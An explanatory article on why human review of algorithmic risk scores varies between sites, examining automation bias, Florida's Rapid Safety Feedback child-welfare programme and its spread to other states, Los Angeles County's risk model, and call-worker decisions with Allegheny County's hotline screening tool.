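# Why human review of algorithmic decisions differs from site to site

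## What happens between a model's output and a decision

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person examines a model's output and the case behind it before an organisation acts. Child protection agencies, hospitals, courts, police forces and health insurers use models that score, rank or flag people. Often the model serves as decision support, meaning its output informs a decision that a person formally makes. That person's role is to catch the model's mistakes and consider information missing from the data. Some laws require human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems.

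Two counties or hospitals that install the same software will get the same score from the same data, but each has its own reviewers, with their own training, workload, powers and managers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) assumes that a tool's recommendation affects the patient or claimant only through the decision. It writes the outcome as Y(D(Z)), where Z is whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation, D is the decision, and Y is what then happens to the person. Two sites can therefore run an identical model and get different outcomes, and a test of the model's accuracy will not show why.

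### One case, from record to follow-up

In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model to find payments likely to be wrong. A clerk enters a claimant's wages from a pay slip. The model combines that entry with the rest of the file and produces a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The office flags any case that scores above its threshold of 0.70, so this one joins a queue for review. A reviewer looks at the pay slips, perhaps telephones the claimant, and either agrees that the payment is wrong or closes the case. If the reviewer agrees, the office cuts the payment or asks for more documents. Weeks later, the claimant may appeal or an auditor may pull the file, and the findings may or may not reach whoever maintains the model.

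Other people shape a case before it reaches the reviewer, who is the most visible person in this chain. A clerk may have mistyped the wages. A manager chose the threshold for flagging cases, which also determines the length of the reviewer's queue. A lower threshold catches more true cases but adds false alarms, which are flagged cases with nothing wrong in them.

The threshold also affects how hard the reviewer's job is. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports a face recognition experiment in which stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but those that remained were harder for people to spot. At the strictest setting, which lets through one false match in 100,000 comparisons of different people, reviewers detected less than half the share of false matches that they did at looser settings. Presumably the pairs that pass a strict threshold look most alike.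 Reviewers at a site that tightens its threshold may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than before.

Follow-up requires a different kind of attention from case review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at overall performance. Someone reviewing one file at a time can't easily notice that the model has become less accurate since spring, or that its false alarms fall mostly on one group of claimants.

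Sites also differ in which cases a person reviews. An office that reviews every case may catch both false alarms and true cases that the model scored too low, but it must spread its staff across the whole caseload. An office that reviews only flagged cases can weed out false alarms but won't find the cases the model missed. A site can also review only refusals. For example, an insurer might let software approve treatment requests and send a doctor only those it would refuse. This protects patients against wrongful refusals but doesn't catch wrongful approvals, which is defensible where wrongful refusals do more harm.

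*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the US food-aid programme, assumes part of this difference. In the simulation, a successful ordinary check of one category of a case corrects every error in that category, including errors the AI could not have detected.

### Two sites with the same model

In this invented example, two benefits offices, Site A and Site B, each have 1,000 cases, 50 of which contain a real error. Both run the same model at the same threshold. It flags 40 of the 50 cases with errors and 95 without, so each office has 135 flags to review. Reviewers at Site A spend 20 minutes on each flag, while those at Site B spend one minute and pass 98% of them.

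| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 45 hours | 2.25 hours |
| True cases acted on | 36 | about 39 |
| False alarms acted on | 19 | about 93 |
| Share of actions that are right | 65% | about 30% |

If Site B had acted on every flag without review, 40 of its 135 actions would have been right, also about 30%. Its reviewers sign every case, but their review doesn't change the accuracy of the outcome.

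Site A acts on fewer real errors than Site B because its reviewers wrongly closed four true cases. Its extra 42.75 hours of review spared about 74 households a wrongful action, at roughly 35 minutes of staff time each. Whether that time is well spent depends on the action, since a stopped payment is more serious than a letter asking for a pay slip. Neither office looks at the ten true cases below the threshold. Site A could look for them by spreading its 45 hours over all 1,000 files, but that would leave only 2.7 minutes per file.

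The example assumes that more time produces better judgments, whereas the food-aid simulation assumes that it doesn't. The simulation's base case allows five minutes to check an AI flag, and halving or doubling that time changes the cost but not which errors reviewers can correct. Real sites probably fall somewhere in between, and where they fall depends on other conditions of the review.

### What can differ from one site to the next

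*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists preconditions for effective review. Reviewers have to get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the skill, authority and willingness to step in, and a workable way to do so. A site can look well staffed on paper and still lack one of these.

The most obvious variable is who reviews the output and what training they have. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting those recommendations less. The study contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall. Because the tasks differed as well as the professions, the gap does not measure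 the value of specialist training, but it does suggest that results from one group of reviewers do not reliably predict how another group will respond.

Reviewers can have very little time for each case. Court staff who check default judgments (rulings against a party who never responded) typically spend about four minutes on each, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). In the study's experiment, participants had up to ten minutes, after which the software marked any requirement they had not finished checking as satisfied. Any site with a time limit needs a rule for unfinished reviews, and that rule will determine the outcome of some cases.

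Reviewers' decisions depend on what they can see and the order in which they see it. A reviewer who sees only a score can do little except agree or guess. Gaube and colleagues add that monitoring suffers when relevant signals arrive late or are scattered across several systems. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming their own view. A site could reduce this reliance by having reviewers read the file first, though this would add minutes to the review.

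Review also depends on the reviewer's power to override the model's recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judges, notes that overrides are common in some settings, including the courts. A high override rate does not prove that review is working, since reviewers can override a model that was right. A very low rate could mean an excellent model or an inattentive reviewer. Formal permission to override may also make little difference if every override requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature while agreement takes one click.

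A reviewer's correct judgment also has little effect unless staff can act on it. If the benefits office has nobody free to visit claimants or examine documents, a careful reviewer and a careless one will produce much the same result.

Reviewers respond to what their employer rewards and punishes. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that encourage reviewers to accept a model's output quickly, and of arrangements that hold reviewers responsible for harm they had no real power to prevent. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. The mere presence of a reviewer can also create an illusion of control. The researcher Ben Green has raised this objection to policies that require human oversight.

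### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and authority may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of resulting error, commission (following wrong advice) and omission (failing to act because the system gave no prompt). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) sets out one way to measure commission errors, which is to record a person's judgment before and after the output appears and count how often wrong output reverses a correct judgment. Counting agreement alone would not measure these errors, because people often agree with a model for good reasons.

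Wrong suggestions from an algorithm can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among the most experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

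Sánchez also reports omission errors in a smaller study of ten breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A site that has people review every case may therefore still lose much of the benefit of review if unflagged cases look safe to the reviewers.

Both experiments used error rates far above those of ordinary practice, and no patient's care depended on the radiologists' readings. How much this matters is disputed. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work resembling their own jobs, and Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the reported bias comes from participants with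 no reason to check carefully. This explanation fits the radiologists poorly, since they were experts reading mammograms. Even if it is right, the bias could still appear at sites where staff are under pressure to clear a queue, because they too may have little reason to check carefully. *Stuck on Suggestions* reviews studies of time pressure whose findings conflict, perhaps because the effect depends on the task.

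Reviewers' reliance on a model also changes as they use it. They may grow more trusting over months of mostly correct output, or see so many false alarms that they stop reading the alerts, a pattern known as alert fatigue. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed such changes. A trial that lasts a few weeks may not show how reviewers will respond to the model a year later.

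### Discretion, fidelity and adaptation

The political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public in effect make policy, because they have wide discretion in applying it. They are trained to respond to each person individually, but their caseloads make that impossible, so they develop routines for handling people in bulk. These routines can be fair and thoughtful, but they can also slide into stereotyping and convenience. Lipsky attributed this mainly to how the jobs are structured. On that account, Site B's one-minute review is what we should expect from decent staff with too many flags, and training them about automation bias would not remove the cause.

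Researchers who study how proven treatments and social programmes spread use related terms. *The Value Equation* (von Thiele Schwarz, Aarons and Hasson, 2019) defines fidelity as the degree to which people carry out a practice as its developers described and tested it. Adaptation is a deliberate change to suit local conditions, whereas drift is a change nobody decided on. Such changes are common. In surveys cited by *Professionals’ management of the fidelity–adaptation dilemma in the use of evidence-based interventions*, between 44% and 88% of users said they had modified some part of a practice.

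Researchers have long disagreed about whether sites should adapt a practice. Fixsen (2025), in *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation*, argues that a site should change its staff and organisation to fit the practice and leave the essential parts of the practice alone. He cites a family therapy programme in Washington State with 25 therapists and 427 families. Among young people whose therapists scored in the top fifth for fidelity, 8% reoffended within a year, compared with 34% in the bottom fifth. This is a correlation, and better therapists may also be better at following a programme. Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues treat the result as a product of three factors: the intervention, its context and the strategy for fitting them together. Context includes staff training, laws and how providers are paid. If a practice worked with highly trained staff, part of its success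 came from them, and a new site can either train its own staff to match or alter the practice to suit the staff it has.

A site that adopts a scoring model gets the original software, but it may not get the review process that went with it. If reviewers go from spending 20 minutes on each flag to spending one because the queue grew, the process has drifted. Another office might adapt the process by checking its results and then deciding to let clerks close simple flags while specialists handle the hard ones. Telling drift from adaptation requires a written account of what the original reviewers did, how long they took and what they looked at, because a site that receives only the software has no standard to compare its own review against.

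Research on oversight has produced few accounts of what happens between a model's output and a decision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) observes that most of this research is either conceptual argument or controlled studies, usually of artificial checking tasks. An experimenter can hold a model fixed and vary how long reviewers have, but will struggle to reproduce a year's backlog, a quota or a supervisor who dislikes overrides. Researchers have to study those conditions at working sites and rely on whatever records the sites have kept.

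## Rapid Safety Feedback: a Florida case-review programme copied to other states

Nine children in Hillsborough County, Florida, died from maltreatment between 2009 and 2011. All were under three, and all but one had an open child protection case while living at home. The state brought in a non-profit, Eckerd Kids (now Eckerd Connects), to run the county's child welfare casework from July 2012. In January 2013 Eckerd launched Rapid Safety Feedback, in which a model picks out cases that resemble earlier ones where a child died, and a quality specialist reads each file and coaches the caseworker. Eckerd later supplied the model and the review together to other states, with training and fidelity checks, so the programme is a fairly direct test of whether the human part of such a system can be reproduced elsewhere.

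### The review in Hillsborough County

Eckerd's staff read the files on the nine deaths in depth, and then every open case in the county, about 1,500 families. Lindert (2016), Eckerd's senior quality director, described the findings in *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee. The fatal cases shared several risk factors, among them a child under three, a parent's unmarried partner in the home, substance abuse and a family history of abuse. The staff also found nine casework problems that could endanger a child, including weak safety plans, poor supervisory reviews and too few home visits. The programme used the risk factors to choose which files to review and turned the casework problems into questions to ask about each one.

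Mindshare Technology, a software company in Tampa, built the model from the state's maltreatment records and ran it every day on new and updated cases. A quality specialist read each flagged file independently of the caseworker, using the short list of practice questions. If any answer raised a concern, the specialist called a meeting with the caseworker and supervisor the same day. They might agree on an immediate home visit, a stronger safety plan or a service for the parents. The specialist tracked each action until it was done. Meetings and coaching continued until the risk was gone, the case closed or the child turned three.

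In an ordinary quality audit, auditors take a random sample of cases and ask up to 200 questions about each. An agency can learn from this how good its casework is overall, which it cannot learn from Rapid Safety Feedback because the programme's specialists see only flagged files. But a random sample will include few of the children in most danger, and auditors with that many questions are unlikely to finish in time to help them.

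Eckerd's specialists also had a different job from the reviewers in the benefits office example, who had to decide whether each flag was right. In Hillsborough, the score was used only to select files for review. The specialist then judged the casework, and even one who trusted the model too much had to answer the practice questions from the record. This is a sensible way to limit automation bias, but it doesn't help children the model fails to flag.

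A new site paid about $200,000 to start and about $90,000 a year for the web portal and fidelity work. Those fees apparently left out the salaries of the people doing the reviews. Lindert gave the subcommittee a list of what any site would need:

- a narrowly defined problem, such as deaths among children with earlier abuse reports
- daily access to the state's case records
- access to quality reviews of casework
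- experienced staff to review the flagged cases and coach the field
- willingness to review cases before harm occurs instead of afterwards

A contractor can build a model and connect it to a database more easily than it can supply experienced reviewers, so a state that was short of reviewers before it signed the contract would still be short of them afterwards.

### Nine deaths, then none

Lindert told Congress that no child in the population Eckerd served had died from maltreatment in the three years after the launch. A commission on child protection in Los Angeles County had already made a stronger claim when it recommended the programme in 2014. The Chronicle of Social Change, a child welfare news site, quoted the commission's report as crediting Hillsborough with a "100 percent reduction in child fatalities". The commission also said the process worked in a jurisdiction of any size, though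 at the time it had run for little more than a year in one county.

Three years without a death would be more surprising if more deaths were expected. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in three years is e^(−3*r*). The same model gives the chance of a run of deaths as bad as the one before Eckerd arrived.

| Average deaths a year | Chance of nine or more in three years | Chance of none in three years |
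|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.01% |

The nine deaths are a poor baseline because the state intervened in Hillsborough after it recorded more deaths in so short a time than any other Florida county. Anyone who takes nine as the normal rate will use the bottom row and conclude that something must have changed. But if 60 counties each averaged one death a year, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one had nine or more in a given three-year period. Officials would send help to that county, and its deaths would probably fall afterwards whatever the help was. This is only an illustration, since Florida's counties vary greatly in size.

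Bad luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop in deaths, since the middle row also makes three years without a death unlikely. But a real improvement could have had causes other than the programme. A new organisation had taken over the casework, and its staff had examined every open case and picked out those with immediate problems before the model ran. Lindert also gave no count for 2012, the year between the nine deaths and the launch. If deaths had already stopped by then, the programme can't have stopped them.

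The result also depends on which children are counted. Four infants died in Hillsborough in 2015, none of them in the programme. Two died while the Sheriff's Office, which handles investigations in the county, was still investigating. The other two died in unsafe sleeping conditions, and the Sheriff's Office did not substantiate abuse or neglect. Leaving these deaths out is reasonable when judging Eckerd's own casework, but a before-and-after comparison has to use the same criteria for which deaths to count in both periods. Eckerd chose its target group after studying the nine deaths, so the group was bound to include most of them.

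Eckerd also reported better casework, including improvements of 25% in the effectiveness of safety plans and 35% in supervisory reviews and follow-up. Reviewers can influence these measures more directly than they can influence deaths. But caseworkers coached on a short list of questions will tend to score better on those questions, so these gains don't establish that any child was safer.

### What other states adopted

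By May 2016 Eckerd and Mindshare were deploying the programme in Oklahoma, Maine, Alaska, Illinois and Connecticut. Lindert told Congress that Eckerd was also working with Casey Family Programs, a foundation, on an independent evaluation of whether the results could be repeated elsewhere, so the states were adopting the programme before this was known. According to The Chronicle of Social Change, Casey and another charity paid for most of this work, while Illinois and Ohio funded their own. Eckerd provided coaching and fidelity reviews, and Mindshare built a predictive model for each state.

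None of these states received an exact copy. Lindert said Eckerd would tailor the model and the practice questions to each place. Oklahoma planned to use the programme during investigations, while Hillsborough had used it on open cases after the investigation. In Florida, the state's own investigators were also to use it during investigations, while the organisations managing open cases kept to Eckerd's version. This deliberate adaptation was a large one, because a Hillsborough specialist could return to a family until the youngest child turned three, whereas an investigation usually ends within a few months.

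Illinois withdrew first, in December 2017. Jackson and Marx (2017) reported in the *Chicago Tribune* that the state's $366,000 programme gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury in the next two years. The agency's director, Beverly Walker, told them that the programme "didn't seem to be predicting much". According to Gizmodo's summary of the *Tribune*'s findings, it gave 4,100 children a 90% probability of such harm and 369 children a 100% probability. The software did not flag two children under two who died after repeated allegations.

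Taken literally, a 90% probability would mean that about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would be killed or severely injured within two years. Eckerd Connects replied that the scores had always measured how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe harm, rather than the probability of such harm, and that the wording on the Illinois portal was confusing until Eckerd corrected it. Its spokesperson added that the 4,100 made up less than 3% of more than 150,000 cases analysed over two years. That percentage is a fair defence of the number of flags, but it doesn't help a caseworker who has read that a child is 90% likely to die or be badly hurt.

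The dispute over who was meant to see the scores matters more for human review. The Chronicle of Social Change cited the *Tribune*'s finding that alerts had alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. Eckerd said it recommended giving scores to experienced professionals trained on its model, not to front-line caseworkers. If both accounts are right, Illinois had the model without the specialist review that made it usable in Hillsborough. A trained team could perhaps have read all the Illinois cases scored at 90 or above, but caseworkers with full caseloads could not. There were about 2,050 such cases a year across the state, while Hillsborough's specialists completed more than 2,000 reviews in three years, or nearly 700 a year, in a single county.

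Eckerd also blamed errors in the state's data, which it said the agency had acknowledged. The agency's plans lend this some support. Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and was considering legislation that would let it keep records of past unproven allegations. A model can't count earlier reports about a child if the records aren't connected, and a reviewer who opens the same file won't see them either. Walker's claim that the model had predicted none of "the bad cases" is harder to assess, because calculating a miss rate would require the number of deaths among flagged children as well as the two missed deaths.

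Walker, the new director, also had political reasons to end the programme, whether or not it worked. The previous director, George Sheldon, had once run Florida's child welfare agency, and he awarded the Illinois contract without competitive bidding. He resigned in June 2017 amid controversy over contracts for former associates.

Maine also stopped, but its officials gave no public reason. When the journalist Todd Feathers requested the state's risk scores in July 2021, its lawyer answered that the department no longer used the model and had lost access to the portal that held the data. Feathers had pointed out in his request, *Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback aggregate data* (2021), that the contract made the department sole owner of that data. Maine apparently could not examine how its own programme had performed. Ohio used the programme only from 2016 to 2017, according to a similar request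 by Feathers. Alaska and Connecticut are listed as adopters, but the lists don't describe who reviewed the cases. It remains unclear why those two states, or Oklahoma, kept or dropped the programme.

States had little evidence to guide their decisions. For *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, a federally commissioned survey of the field, Teixeira and Boyas (2017) interviewed twelve agencies, vendors and researchers. No agency would comment on its model's accuracy or impact, saying too little time had passed. Agencies that had chosen to predict deaths cited a federal commission whose 2016 report had featured Hillsborough as a promising example. Some agencies planned to show caseworkers detailed risk scores, an issue that had caused trouble in Illinois, while others meant to restrict the scores to call-centre screening.

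### The statewide evaluation

*Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), a controlled test published nine years after the launch, followed children in one state over several years. The model had identified all the children in the main comparison as being at high risk of repeated maltreatment. Some received the extra review and coaching during an investigation, and others received the state's usual service. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that children were not assigned to the groups at random. Researchers looked for severe physical or sexual abuse or severe neglect within 12 months of an earlier investigation. These outcomes are much more common than death, so a study has a better chance of detecting an effect on them.

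The researchers found no benefit. The joint odds ratio for children who were both high-risk and in the programme was 1.05, where 1 means no difference and a lower figure would indicate a benefit. If 10% of high-risk children suffered severe maltreatment under the usual service, that ratio would mean about 10.4% did with the extra review. This small increase is no reason to think the reviews did harm. But the published abstract gives no confidence interval or sample size, so a modest benefit can't be ruled out from the ratio alone. The abstract also doesn't name the state, so the result can't be linked to reports about reviewers in Illinois or Maine.

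Poor fidelity is the explanation most favourable to Eckerd. On this view, the process works when experienced specialists carry it out as designed, but the state did not manage that. The Illinois accounts make this plausible for at least one site. It could be tested by comparing outcomes between well-conducted and badly conducted reviews, as the Washington State family therapy study did with its therapists. Without such evidence, poor fidelity could be used to excuse any failure. Eckerd carried out fidelity reviews in the states it served, so some of the necessary data should once have existed.

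The researchers suggested that the outcome was too distant, since the process is meant to produce a good investigation and a sound safety plan, and much can happen to a family in the following year. This fits the move from open cases to investigations, because the statewide reviewers, unlike Hillsborough's specialists, did not keep checking while the danger lasted. It is also a considerable concession, because states bought the programme to prevent serious harm to children, and Eckerd's testimony had led them to expect more than better investigations with no change in the rate of severe maltreatment.

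It is also possible that the review never had much effect, even in Hillsborough. The original evidence was a small count from one county after an exceptional run of deaths, with a new organisation in charge and no comparison group. This looks like the best explanation on the available evidence, because the programme's one controlled test found no effect and the first result can be explained without the review. Failure to follow the original method closely may still have worsened results in some states. But even a new site that copied Hillsborough's reviewers perfectly would have no good reason to expect the same results.

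### Los Angeles County

Los Angeles County, whose commission had praised the Florida programme in 2014, began using a risk model in three of its child welfare department's regional offices in August 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model uses 292 features of a family's records to predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years. An investigation that scores in the top 10% and involves a child aged ten or younger receives "enhanced support", which mainly means closer supervision. The county relied on its existing supervisors for this, whereas Eckerd had used separate quality specialists.

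The claimed result is a 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths after these high-risk investigations, compared with similar investigations in other offices. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a paper advocating predictive models in child protection, repeats the figure and cites county slides from September 2024. That month, Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* announced "significant improvements in child safety", based on an analysis by the county and university researchers covering August 2021 to December 2023. The figure therefore traces back to the county's own analysis, and the fullest recent summary comes from people who helped develop the model.

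The comparison is better than Hillsborough's, because the other offices had investigations with equally high scores over the same period. Children in the pilot offices also received more staff contacts and other services during the investigation, which could plausibly explain an effect. But Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues call the fall statistically significant without giving the number of deaths and near-deaths or a confidence interval. If such events are independent, a 23% fall would reach the usual level of significance only if the pilot offices had roughly 60 or more of them, even if the comparison rate were known exactly. Readers can't tell whether the three offices had that many, or how the county allowed for existing differences between those offices and the rest.

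The county has since been extending the tool to all its offices, and the last is due to start in late summer 2026. After that, there will be no offices without the tool to compare against, although the staggered start dates could still allow a comparison for 2025 and 2026.

Three Los Angeles offices also review the same flag in different ways, because the county let each office design its own review. In July 2025 the county began using the model to flag low-risk reports that the hotline had already accepted, so that staff could consider closing them without a full investigation. To qualify, a report must score in the lower half and meet other conditions, such as having no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse.

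| | Palmdale | Santa Clarita | Torrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged, July to December 2025 | 78 of 524 | 134 of 542 | 166 of 939 |
| Meeting | Weekly, one hour | Weekly, one hour | As needed, 10 to 30 minutes |
| Usual attendance | About five | Up to nine, sometimes more | Caseworker, supervisor and administrator |
| Reports considered | Received Friday to Monday | Received Friday to Monday | Received any day |
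| Calls to people who know the family | No | Yes, sometimes including parents | Yes |
| Work credit for the caseworker if the report closes | No | No | Yes |

A family reported on a Wednesday could therefore get a second look in Torrance but a full investigation in Palmdale, even with the same score. These differences came mostly from staffing. Torrance had too many reports and too compressed a working week to hold fixed meetings. In the other two offices, the assigned caseworker usually had one day to prepare, which limited how many reports the group could consider.

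Reviewers in all three offices found flagged neglect reports in which the hotline worker's written account described circumstances that plainly needed investigation. The families had little history with the agency, so the model had given them low scores. Human review should catch this sort of mistake, and staff did because they read the account before deciding whether to hold a meeting.

The offices also handled incentives differently. A caseworker who gathers information and helps close a report goes back into the rotation for new cases and gets no credit for the work. Torrance began giving credit for it. This could encourage caseworkers to close reports too readily, so supervisors there check each report first and forward only those they think qualify. The county planned to monitor results for three months from May 2026, including whether anyone reports the same children again. Until those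 results are available, nobody can say which office's review is safest.

### The federal demonstration sites

The federal government is now paying for more sites. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the agency that oversees federal child welfare funding, held a meeting on predictive models in December 2025. Its 2026 brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, encourages states to adopt these models for several purposes, including choosing cases for real-time quality review, which is essentially the idea behind Rapid Safety Feedback. The brief's key points mention promising results from trials and quasi-experimental studies but not the 2022 evaluation.

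ACF announced a $6 million competition in May 2026 and chose ten jurisdictions from 21 applications. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the winners, including Oklahoma and Ohio, which had both adopted Eckerd's programme earlier, and Indiana, which had been developing a version. Each receives about $600,000 for a three-year pilot that was due to begin on September 30. Three years of Eckerd's programme would have cost about $470,000 at Eckerd's 2016 prices, excluding reviewers' pay, so the grant won't support many experienced staff. Some sites will use models to sort hotline calls, and others will use them for foster placements or paperwork.

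Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". That description also fits the Illinois programme, whose model never made decisions. The grants require staff training, quality assurance and an evaluation, which is more than most earlier adopters had to promise. ACF also plans to follow the pilots alongside data from its campaign to raise the ratio of foster homes to children in care. That ratio can improve for many reasons unrelated to whether a reviewer noticed a child in danger, so a site that wants to learn whether its reviews prevent harm will need a comparison group and a record of what its reviewers did.

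## Child-abuse hotlines: the same kind of score in different counties

A child protection agency makes its first decision about a family when someone, often a teacher or a nurse, calls its hotline to report a concern about a child. Staff either screen the report in for investigation or assessment, or screen it out and take no further action. Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation is intrusive and often stigmatising. Staff must decide quickly, using the caller's account and the government's records on everyone in the household, which can run to hundreds of items.

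Some counties now give hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 that condenses those records. The best-known scoring tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that the tool's first version contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened it in. Staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report, so if one child scored 6 and 12 and a sibling scored 17 and 9, the screen showed 17. The county labelled scores of 15 and above as high risk.

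A large county in the western United States began using a similar-looking score in December 2021. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the score in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* without naming the county. The model predicts only whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. It uses 460 features, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. Its designers deliberately left out the current allegation, so a family with no record will tend to get a low score however alarming the call. Call workers in Allegheny complained of the same gap in their tool. Reviewers in both counties therefore have to consider what the caller said as well as the score.

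Some of the researchers helped build or audit the tools. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that built Allegheny's tool, and the same designers have worked on others for Los Angeles and for Douglas County, Colorado. Alexandra Chouldechova, who co-wrote three studies of Allegheny's call workers, had earlier audited the county's tool for fairness.

### Who makes the decision

| | Allegheny County | Western county |
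|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A call worker recommends and a supervisor decides | A facilitator and up to three caseworkers decide together |
| Place in their job | Main task for the full-time call workers | A duty they perform several times a month |
| Time for each report | 25 to 35 minutes for the call and write-up | About 15 minutes of discussion |
| When staff see the score | After the call worker has entered the facts | During the meeting |
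| Rule for the highest scores | A supervisor must approve screening out | None |

Allegheny's rule applies to reports in which a child's foster-care score is 18 or higher. The tool labels these "mandatory" screen-ins, but supervisors can override the label if they document their reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21% of the children with this label. Allegheny's call workers and supervisors also sit close together, so they overhear one another's cases and ask for second opinions.

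In the western county, a hotline supervisor sends emergencies straight to a caseworker or the police and settles about a quarter of all calls without a team. The rest go to one-hour team meetings, each covering up to four reports. Staff sign up for meetings around their own schedules, so the teams usually change from one meeting to the next. The county told facilitators to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise run the discussion as before.

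Haim and Vaithianathan think group discussion makes automation bias less of a worry. That seems reasonable, but the protection is weaker on busy days, because if a team runs out of time, its lead supervisor decides the remaining reports alone.

### When the tool showed the wrong score

From the start, some database queries in Allegheny's tool returned zeros instead of the real figures, which usually made a family's risk score lower than it would have been with correct data. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors as an experiment, but the fault let them see what staff did when a score was wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the corrected ones for 11,802 reports between August 2016 and December 2017.

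Staff made up for many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Later investigations supported these decisions. The county provided services in more than half of the cases with understated scores that it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

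Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory screen-ins, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. Some families in the wrongly labelled cases may have needed an investigation for reasons the score didn't cover.

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the fault with stronger methods in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, allowing for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. They found that the odds of a call being screened in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. But the fault had not affected families at random, and those with understated scores tended to be in more serious trouble than others with the same correct score. Call workers may have responded to what they heard and read without suspecting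 that the score was wrong.

The reanalysis also offers little evidence on false alarms, because only 41 reports wrongly carried the mandatory label. The odds of being screened in were roughly 2.4 times as high for these reports as for similar ones without the label, and the resulting investigations led to services less often. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but with so few reports, the difference in screening odds did not reach the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

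De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff could correct the scores. They could look up the accurate records in a separate system, and many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. If a county had replaced those records with a summary drawn from the same faulty queries, its staff would have lost the ability to check the scores against accurate data.

The fault lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* by Cheng and Chouldechova (2022; the first author is a different Cheng). For two and a half years, call workers reached sensible decisions on many of the affected families without knowing that the tool was broken. Good review of individual cases limited the damage, but finding the fault required somebody to compare the model's inputs with the records.

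### Senior and junior call workers

Newer call workers in Allegheny apparently compensated for the fault as well as their senior colleagues did, which suggests that experience from before the tool doesn't explain these corrections. Cheng and Chouldechova divided the county's 76 call workers into three groups. Eleven senior workers had each handled at least 300 reports before the launch and 300 after it. Sixteen junior workers had started after the launch, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff. When the displayed score was too low and no mandatory label applied, all three groups raised their screen-in rates by about 14 or 15 percentage points.

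The groups differed much more in how readily they screened reports in. The study covers 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019, with an average displayed score of about 13. At that score, the regressions imply that the screen-in rate for senior workers was about 12 percentage points higher than for either of the other groups. Adjusting for the supervisor, the month and the details of the report reduces the gap between senior and junior workers to about 6 points.

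Among senior workers, each extra point on the 20-point scale went with a rise of only 0.8 percentage points in the screen-in rate, after the same adjustments. The six-percentage-point gap between senior and junior workers was therefore about as large as the difference associated with seven or eight extra points on a family's score.

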